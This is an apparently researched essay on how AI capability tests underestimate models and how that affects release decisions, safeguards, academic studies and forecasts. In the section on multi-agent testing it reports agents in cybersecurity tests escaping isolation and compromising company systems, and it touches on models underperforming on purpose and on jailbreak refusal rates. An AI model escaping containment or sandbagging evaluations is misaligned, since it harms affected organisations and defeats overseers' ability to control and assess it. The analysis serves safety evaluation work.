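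### Which version to test

A model may pass a test because it lacks the dangerous ability or because it refuses to help. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) argues that companies should test models both without safeguards and with them. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model's parameters, and tests with safeguards show how well the safeguards work.

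Bowen and colleagues give an example using two models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so a team that tested only for compliance would have considered them about equally safe. But o1 answered 70% to 75% of related knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for Gemini, so anyone who got past the safeguards would probably have found o1 more useful. Bowen and colleagues used knowledge questions that the public versions would answer because they had no access to versions without safeguards.

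Research from July 2025 found that most companies reported only one of the two kinds of test. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing "helpful-only" versions, which comply with requests that the public version refuses. OpenAI used one for its most demanding biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with the safeguard classifiers off. The helpful-only version scored about the same as the ordinary one on OpenAI's new tests, so refusals probably don't explain why Astra fell short of the pass marks. Refusals mattered more on another biology test, where Astra scored 48% when they counted as failures and 63% after an adjustment for them.

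Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online manipulation campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused.

A helpful-only model may have had no training in the dangerous task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should also fine-tune a version for each dangerous task to see how well someone could get the model to perform it. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was following through. One commenter, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, wrote almost three years later that he was surprised such fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

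### What many agents can do together

A red team may test the right version on the right task and still underestimate what a group of agents can do, because it tests only one. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an agent has a 30% chance of completing each. One agent, trying each step once, completes all ten about 6 times in a million. If 20 agents try every step independently and share whatever works, at least one will almost always succeed at each step, and the group completes the attack 99% of the time. Real agents share weaknesses and get in each other's way, so the advantage will usually be smaller. It also requires agents to recognise a success and pass it on.

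According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests escaped isolation in July 2026 and together compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, achieving far more than any of them might have alone. OpenAI also blamed misalignment and missing monitoring, so underestimating what the agents could do together was at most part of the cause.

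### The case for a short list

Red teams have a good reason not to test for unlikely threats. A team with time for 3,000 attempts can make 300 on each of ten threats and, if none succeed, bound each success rate at about 1%. If it spreads those attempts over 100 threats, it gets 30 on each and a bound of about 10%, which is too high to be reassuring about the threats that matter most.

Finding an ability takes fewer attempts than ruling out a rare failure. If a model succeeds at something 10% of the time, 30 attempts will reveal it 96% of the time. A handful of photos would probably have been enough to reveal o3's skill at working out where photos were taken. It can therefore be worth checking briefly for many unlikely abilities, as long as the elicitation is good enough for them to appear. Tests can also reveal more than their designers were looking for. In a test of whether it could build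 attacks from known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

Developers can also catch some of what tests miss by releasing a model in stages and monitoring its use. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and to use automatic monitors that stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI previously limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request and continued testing during the preview. Anthropic likewise limited Mythos 5 to a few partners. If a harmful result occurs once in 1,000 requests, a preview with 10,000 similar requests should produce about ten cases before the wider release.

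Trusted partners, though, are unlikely to make the requests that criminals would. Monitors also look mainly for harms that somebody has anticipated, so they may miss the same threats the red team missed. For example, a request to identify where a photo was taken looks harmless whether it comes from a tourist or a stalker. Bova and colleagues doubt that testing after release will quickly correct underestimates of danger before a concrete hazard comes to light. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't monitor every copy or recall them.

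## What underestimation does to release decisions

The argument that underestimation is dangerous by itself starts with how developers choose safeguards. They have to choose them before release, based on estimates of what the model can do. Those estimates rely mainly on the developers' own tests and tend to be too low. After release, users get the model to do things that the tests missed, without retraining it. Someone can then do harm that stronger safeguards would have prevented, even though the developer deceived nobody and broke no rule.

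### Checking the premises

Under companies' policies, safeguards depend on a model's estimated capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches a "High" threshold to have safeguards against severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explained that until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Similarly, under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable for further development and release.

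Besides a model's capability, Google considers whether competing models are just as capable and poorly protected, in which case its own release would add little risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's commitment to follow its strictest standards regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

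Test results may also matter less than these policies suggest. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, doubted in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the results affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, better tests would prevent little harm. But test results did lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI to delay a model in August 2026.

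The evidence that estimates are too low is good for careful tests of agents on new, private tasks, and weaker for old public benchmarks. Stein-Perlman adds two examples from tests of AI research skill. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had measured the same model at 0.51. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Anthropic had also warned that its scores weren't directly comparable to METR's.

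Underestimating a model changes its safeguards only if the estimate falls below a threshold that the model has reached. Meta badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo on one set of security exercises, but according to Stein-Perlman the model still had no dangerous cyber capabilities. The same error would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

Late discoveries show that users can reach missed abilities without retraining a model, but the argument also depends on some of those users being dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably draw more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than states, which have more money and specialists. As long as models are no better than human experts, a state may find it easier to do the work itself than to get a model to do it. That would change if a model exceeded human ability or made an attack much cheaper. Amateurs don't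 have to discover a good scaffold themselves if somebody else publishes one.

Underestimating a model could lead to harm even if the developer is honest and breaks no rules. For example, a developer might test a model with 2.5 million tokens per task, find it below the threshold, report this accurately and release it with ordinary safeguards. Six months later, a criminal could give the model 50 million tokens and a better scaffold, and use it to break into a hospital network. If the rules make safeguards depend on the developer's own estimate, the developer would have complied with all of them. None of the late discoveries described earlier led to a documented attack, so this kind of harm is not known to have happened.

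### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a dangerous threshold. Its tests miss 30% of models that are above the threshold and wrongly flag 5% of those below it. If the model passes, then

chance that it is above the threshold = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7.3%

Better elicitation that cuts the misses to 10% lowers this chance to about 2.6%. Whether the model should still get stronger safeguards depends on what they cost and what they could prevent. Let p be the chance that a passing model is above the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss if the model is above the threshold and has no such safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when p × L is greater than C, or

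L / C > 1 / p

| | Tests miss 30% | Tests miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pass, out of 100 | 82 | 78 |
| Passing models that are above the threshold | 6 | 2 |
| Chance that a passing model is above it | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Loss that justifies safeguards after a pass | Over 13.7 times their cost | Over 39 times their cost |

For example, suppose a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, 20 times the $100 million that safeguards would cost. A model that passes the weaker tests still carries an expected loss of about $146 million, so the safeguards are worth their cost. If it passes the better tests instead, the expected loss is about $51 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

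If the developer's tests miss 30% of dangerous models but it believes they miss only 10%, it will save $100 million on safeguards and accept an expected loss of $146 million. It could have decided correctly if it had known the true miss rate. The false belief changes the decision only when the ratio of the potential loss to the cost of safeguards is between 13.7 and 39. Below that range, safeguards aren't worth their cost after a model passes, whether the tests miss 10% or 30%. Above it, they are worth their cost in both cases.

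These results depend heavily on the 20% starting estimate. If it is 5% instead, the chance remaining after a pass is about 1.6% with the weaker tests and 0.6% with the better ones. For the safeguards to be worth adding, the loss then has to be about 61 times their cost with the weaker tests and 182 times with the better ones. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, all these ratios double.

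### Safety margins

A developer can allow for low estimates by requiring safeguards once the measured score comes within a set margin of the threshold. The margin protects against underestimation if it is at least as large as the elicitation gap plus whatever users gain from better methods before the next test.

In the example from the beginning, testers measured a score of 44 on security exercises, but a determined user could reach 70. If the threshold for safeguards is 60, a margin of 10 points applies them to models that score at least 50 in testing, which leaves this model without them. A margin of 20 points lowers the cutoff to 40 and covers it. The larger margin also covers a model that scores 44 and could never do better than 46, so its users face safeguards they didn't need.

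The margin is hard to set because nobody knows how far tests underestimate a model. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and reserved 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that a sixfold buffer was too small, since some single improvements in prompting or tools raised performance by more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would.

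Anthropic replaced the numbers with a requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It also extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A longer interval calls for a wider margin because methods have more time to improve, but more thorough tests reduce the margin needed.

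Google sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, Google investigates further and plans its response, which usually includes stronger safeguards. But if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the closer investigation is more accurate than the first tests. But if both underestimate the model for the same reason, Google would be removing its safety margin when the model is closer to the critical level than it thinks.

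Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk, and says its tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than its own staff and can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

### When a developer can't rule out a danger

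A stricter approach is to require safeguards unless the developer can show that they are unnecessary. Suppose the developer omits them only if the chance that the model is above the threshold is under 5%. Passing the tests that miss 30% leaves a chance of 7.3%, so the model still gets safeguards. Passing the better tests leaves 2.6%, so the developer can release the model without them. Under this rule, poor elicitation costs the developer money instead of exposing the public to danger, which gives the developer a reason to test well. The developer still needs a realistic estimate of how often its tests miss.

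Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed ordinary protections only for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with a basic scientific or technical education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model had been far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tasks, including some on acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

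Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed its stricter protections, called ASL-3, though it had not established that the model was above the threshold. The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only on biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters. They included limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow a thief down because the parameters are a very large amount of data. Anthropic had planned to introduce the protections early, partly to practise using them before they became necessary. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

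OpenAI faced a similar decision over Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place.

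Further tests supported the caution. In one, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger safeguards and a *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first announcement. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's restrictions on cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

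In both cases, the developers became cautious because their models did unusually well on tests. A model that the tests badly underestimate would score low and might not prompt the same caution. Testers are therefore most likely to say that they "cannot rule out" a danger when the elicitation gap is small enough for the tests to show signs of it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without ASL-3 protections because its scores were only modestly better than the previous model's. Stein-Perlman objects that Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still have dangerous capabilities.

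### What the rules require on elicitation

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed requirements. It sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose other ways to comply, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act in August 2026. The table compares the code with three company policies.

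| Rules | What triggers stronger safeguards | Elicitation | Allowance for low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, July 2025 | Risk levels that the developer defines in advance | At least state of the art, matching likely attackers and expected use | A safety margin that takes poor elicitation into account |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" before release, "Critical" during development | Designed to detect when a model reaches a threshold | A conservative upper bound, or better elicitation, if a model underperforms on purpose |
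| Google, April 2026 | Critical levels, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Appropriate scaffolds and computing for the systems people are likely to build | Alert thresholds |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability thresholds, each calling for a strong argument that the risk is low | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no fixed tests | No fixed numerical buffer since 2024 |

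The code also covers the practical causes of low scores. Testers should have enough computing for long runs and repeats, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can find software faults and refusals that lower the results. For most serious risks, the code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate testing time. A developer that signs the code and makes no allowance for poor elicitation would therefore be breaking it. At least in Europe, this weakens the claim that underestimation can cause harm while everyone follows the rules.

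CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they have to do so in advance. The code doesn't set the size of the safety margin either, so a developer could comply with a margin that turns out to be too small.

Two exemptions in the code could also extend the effects of an underestimate. A developer may skip outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If testers had underestimated the earlier model, a developer relying on this comparison could underestimate the new one too. The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable model has open weights. A developer that underestimated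 its own model could wrongly conclude that its weights didn't need that protection.

### Reports that don't explain their conclusions

Even good elicitation won't lead to the right safeguards if the developer misreads the results. Stein-Perlman's main criticism of the reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 was that the companies didn't explain why the results showed that their models were safe. For example, OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without saying what result would have put it above.

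OpenAI argued that its models didn't succeed often enough on professional-level cybersecurity exercises, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons, but no human scores for comparison. The problem in these cases was that a developer can dismiss a high score if it never says which score would count as dangerous.

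There may be good reasons to demand very high scores. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that existing tests didn't require long-term memory or continued learning, so they overstated how useful a model would be in real work. A company that relies on this argument could say so in its report and state what result would change its mind. Stein-Perlman thought this should be easy, whereas better elicitation would take more resources.

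Other reviews from 2025 found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most published evaluations left out important context, such as what kind of access testers had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends more openness about chemical and biological tests where reporting is still limited. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' reports with the EU code that November and found elicitation methods that included flexible token limits in cyber tests.

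The code requires developers to justify their decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, with details of the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also describe how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of its work from each relevant test. An official who reads those samples might notice that a model kept running out of tokens or failing to operate a tool, which readers can't see from a published score alone.

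### Why open weights make a low estimate permanent

A developer that hosts its model can respond when somebody discovers a missed ability, but it can't recall weights it has published. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in All Global News, *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*).

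Suppose a missed ability causes $50 million of damage a month once attackers know about it. If a developer that hosts the model needs two months to respond, the loss is $100 million. If the parameters are public and the ability stays useful to attackers for three years, the loss is $1.8 billion. A precaution costing $20 million would prevent a loss 5 times its cost for the hosted model and 90 times its cost for the open one. With the figures from the earlier example, passing either set of tests would justify skipping the precaution for the hosted model but not for the open one.

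The precautions differ, though. Users can train an open model to stop refusing requests, so the main precaution is to withhold its parameters, which means giving up the benefits of an open release. If those benefits are worth $100 million, the ratio for the open model falls to 18. Withholding it would then be justified if it had passed tests with weaker elicitation, but not if the elicitation had been better.

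Barnett and Thiergart note that publishing a model's parameters removes advantages that testers otherwise have over attackers, such as being able to fine-tune the model for a dangerous task. A thief who steals a closed model's parameters can also fine-tune it this way.

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem by imitating a capable attacker before it released gpt-oss, the model that Altman had postponed. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version did worse than OpenAI's o3 in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI published the parameters in August 2025.

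The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below the High threshold, a conclusion Stein-Perlman found unsupported. The comparison with other open models doesn't depend on o3's rating, but it shows only that the release added little danger at the time, not what better methods will eventually get gpt-oss to do.

### What too much caution costs

Developers can also make safeguards too strict, which mostly burdens legitimate users. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. If the model wasn't capable enough to help the attackers, blocking them had no benefit. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including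 long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Delaying a release also does harm, especially if the model can find flaws in software that defenders could then repair. If attackers will have an equally good model in six months, a one-month delay shortens defenders' head start by a sixth. A developer can avoid some of this harm by giving defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. But the developer then decides who gets the head start, and a small business or an independent researcher may have to wait. Restricting access also means fewer outsiders can notice if the developer has misjudged the model.

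Unnecessary warnings can make people less willing to believe later ones. In the earlier example, a developer that insists on a chance below 5% but has the weaker tests can't clear any model. It gives stronger safeguards to all 100, though only 20 need them. With the better tests, it gives them to 22 models, 18 of which need them. Better elicitation would therefore make its warnings more credible and catch more dangerous models.

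OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the best-known example of one that many people came to see as excessive. In February 2019, the company announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. No well-documented catastrophe followed the full release, so the nine-month delay probably prevented little harm, although it gave researchers some time to study the risks.

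The GPT-2 decision is a poor guide to those of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI was worried then about what people might do with fluent text, but it delayed Astra because the model could already carry out attacks in tests. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it didn't know whether its caution was necessary, but it had chosen safeguards it could later remove. That makes an overestimate easier to correct than an underestimate of a model with open weights.

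## What underestimation does to published research and forecasts

Most people with opinions about AI have never tested a model or read a developer's safety report. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and officials learn what models can do partly from published studies, which take months to write and review. Because of this delay, even a study that measured an older model correctly can lead readers to underestimate the models available when they read it.

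### Studies of outdated models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how outdated the models in published studies are. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing illness or writing code, and gave a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek language model to record, from each paper's title and abstract, which models the paper tested and how broadly it worded its conclusion. Two people also coded a sample, which the researchers used to correct for the DeepSeek model's mistakes in judging the conclusions.

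They ranked the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper,

gap = score of the best model available when the researchers ran their test − score of the best model they tested

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which are one major version and one price tier apart. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind on the day of its test. Someone who reads it two years after the test and takes it as current is behind by roughly another 25 points.

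The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. Researchers moved to newer models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from early 2026.

The way the papers report their results makes the problem worse. About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. Only 2.2% of abstracts about models that can reason before answering mentioned whether reasoning was on. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could get, only 21.2% mentioned it. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% mentioned whether the model had access to them.

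Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Although nobody has misreported a number, a doctor who reads the abstract would be wrong to conclude that a reasoning model with a search engine would fail too.

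Only part of this lag is an elicitation gap as defined here. A study that switches reasoning off may underestimate the model it tests, but some of the lag comes from studies that test old models and may measure them accurately. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate both problems together using SWE-bench Verified. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, including a weaker model, no reasoning and no tools, which lower it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model version. The calculation multiplies the losses, which assumes they are independent, so it shows how losses could compound and doesn't estimate the loss in a typical paper.

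### How far behind the papers really are

The size of the gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, and fewer than a fifth of the full texts say when that was. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the researchers had really tested a year before publication, the best model available to them would have been weaker and the gap smaller.

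| Assumed date of the test | Papers | Median gap, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a date | 746 | 3.52 |

A gap of 3.52 points is less than half the difference between the two Claude models, and equals three to four months of progress. The assumed dates may be too late, which would inflate the main figure. But researchers who report their dates may take more care to test a recent model, in which case the 746 papers aren't typical. The audit can't separate these explanations, so the direction of the lag is much better established than its size.

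Smaller choices in the audit's method also affect its results. When a paper says only "ChatGPT", the audit counts the model as GPT-3.5. Inferring the model from the date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01. A separate analysis looked at papers that tested a weaker model when its developer also offered a stronger one from about the same time. The median difference was 12.63 points. In most of those cases, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and changing GPT-4's release date by one day lowers the median to 8.54.

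Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, although they had also expected this. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

Results from old models can mislead readers more when they report failures than when they report successes. If a 2023 model passed a test, better models can usually pass it too, so a finding that AI can do a task tends to remain true, while a finding that it can't may be out of date within months. How often this has happened is unknown, because Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments. Some of the failures in the 18,574 papers they studied would probably persist with the best model and a good setup.

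Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that authors state the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and what level of AI the conclusion is meant to cover. This would take about two sentences and would let readers see that a result was old, though they would still have to find out what newer models can do. They also ask funders to pay for access to better models, since a researcher with no budget may have little choice but to test a cheap one.

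### How a low measurement bends a trend

Forecasters often draw a line through past measurements and extend it. If every measurement is too low by the same factor, the line is too low but has the right slope. The slope is wrong only if the size of the error changes over time. For time horizons, let f be the share of a model's true horizon that a test captures. Then

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂(f)

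If the true horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the fraction of it that is measured falls from one half to one quarter over the same year, the measured horizon grows only fourfold, and a forecaster would calculate a doubling time of six months.

The first kind of error seems to affect METR's software tasks more than the second. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by around five months if the doubling time is about four months. If METR gave its harder tasks to more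 skilled people, that would affect the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024. The implied yearly growth rose from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too short to measure either model well.

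AISI kept the same low limit of 2.5 million tokens for comparability, so better elicitation doesn't explain why those two models beat the trend. But when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task, it found that the trend across models released over about a year was roughly 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the higher limit.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter to a forecaster who wants to know when models will complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. AISI put the horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with the small budget and 14 with the large one. The last row assumes that the 4.7-month trend becomes 60% steeper, though AISI fitted the two trends to different periods.

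| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 months | 35 |
| 2 hours | 4.7 months | 20 |
| 14 hours | 2.9 months | 4 |

None of these predictions is reliable, because AISI's longest narrow task takes only 12 hours. But a forecaster could expect either three years of warning or four months, depending on which trend and token budget they use.

Raising the budget partway through a series creates the opposite error. If testers gave last year's model 2.5 million tokens and this year's model 50 million, the larger budget alone could lengthen the horizon sevenfold, which would look like 13 extra months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Forecasters therefore need to keep the budget constant when measuring the pace of progress, but use a realistic budget when judging the present danger.

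A test with tight limits may also hide an acceleration in progress. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared and found it in three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests these restrictions as one explanation, adding that developers had not focused their recent training on this kind of work. If so, the test accurately measured what models could do under those conditions but was a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

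### Two sources of error in a forecast

A forecaster can start from the wrong level, assume the wrong rate of progress, or both. If capability grows by a steady number of doublings per month, then after h months

error = starting error + h × error in the rate

with each error measured in doublings. A sevenfold underestimate of the horizon is an error of about 2.8 doublings. Assuming a doubling time of 8 months when the real one is 4.7 adds about 0.09 doublings a month, which takes 32 months to reach the same size. Better elicitation would therefore help most with forecasts for the next year or two. Over longer periods, the assumed rate matters more.

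The best-known forecasting miss happened mostly because a model received new training. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best published score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva, a version of the language model PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text.

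Minerva scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, and voting among many answers raised that to 50.3%. PaLM, without Minerva's specialised training, had scored only 8.8%. So the forecasters were nearly right about what a large general model could do with ordinary prompting, but they didn't foresee how much specialised training would add, and voting increased the error. More thorough tests of the models available in 2021 might have raised their forecast somewhat, but they could not have included Minerva's training.

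In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. One event doesn't prove a 2.3% forecast wrong, but both groups had clearly expected slower progress. They were forecasting three years ahead, before reasoning models existed, so this too looks mainly like an error about the rate of progress.

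The result was different in virology. In a survey the institute published in 2025, most of the experts in biology and biosecurity expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and the test's developers then found that o3 had already done so in April 2025, within months of the experts' answers. Progress over a few months can hardly explain an error of more than five years, so the experts had probably underestimated existing models. They may also have overestimated people, since virologists averaged only about 22% on questions chosen to match their expertise. This is the clearest case here where better information about the present would have improved a forecast.

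Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. Steinhardt's forecasters expected models to correctly classify 70.4% of images that an attacker had subtly altered, but the best result was 66.6%. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Hinton seems to have treated reading images as nearly the whole job. The economists and machine learning specialists in METR's 2025 trial made a similar mistake when they predicted that AI would save experienced programmers almost 40% of their time.

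Steinhardt's and the institute's questions are better evidence than Hinton's remark, because they were fixed before anyone knew the answers and so include errors in both directions. Together they suggest that forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on benchmarks and examinations. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of real work, where several famous forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred.

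Extending a trend has sometimes worked better than asking experts. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four models from 2025 with METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every seven months. The models were one to three months ahead of that trend. A model three months ahead has a horizon about 35% longer than expected, which is a small error compared with those on the olympiad and virology.

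### A change of pace in pretraining

Even perfect knowledge of present models would not reveal when progress will speed up. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 are an unusually clean example because the measurement hardly depends on elicitation.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

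loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity, and here it would be 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four tokens. The model only has to assign probabilities to a fixed text, so it can't fail for lack of a tool, a scaffold or a larger token budget.

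*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on safety standards. OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its internal software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

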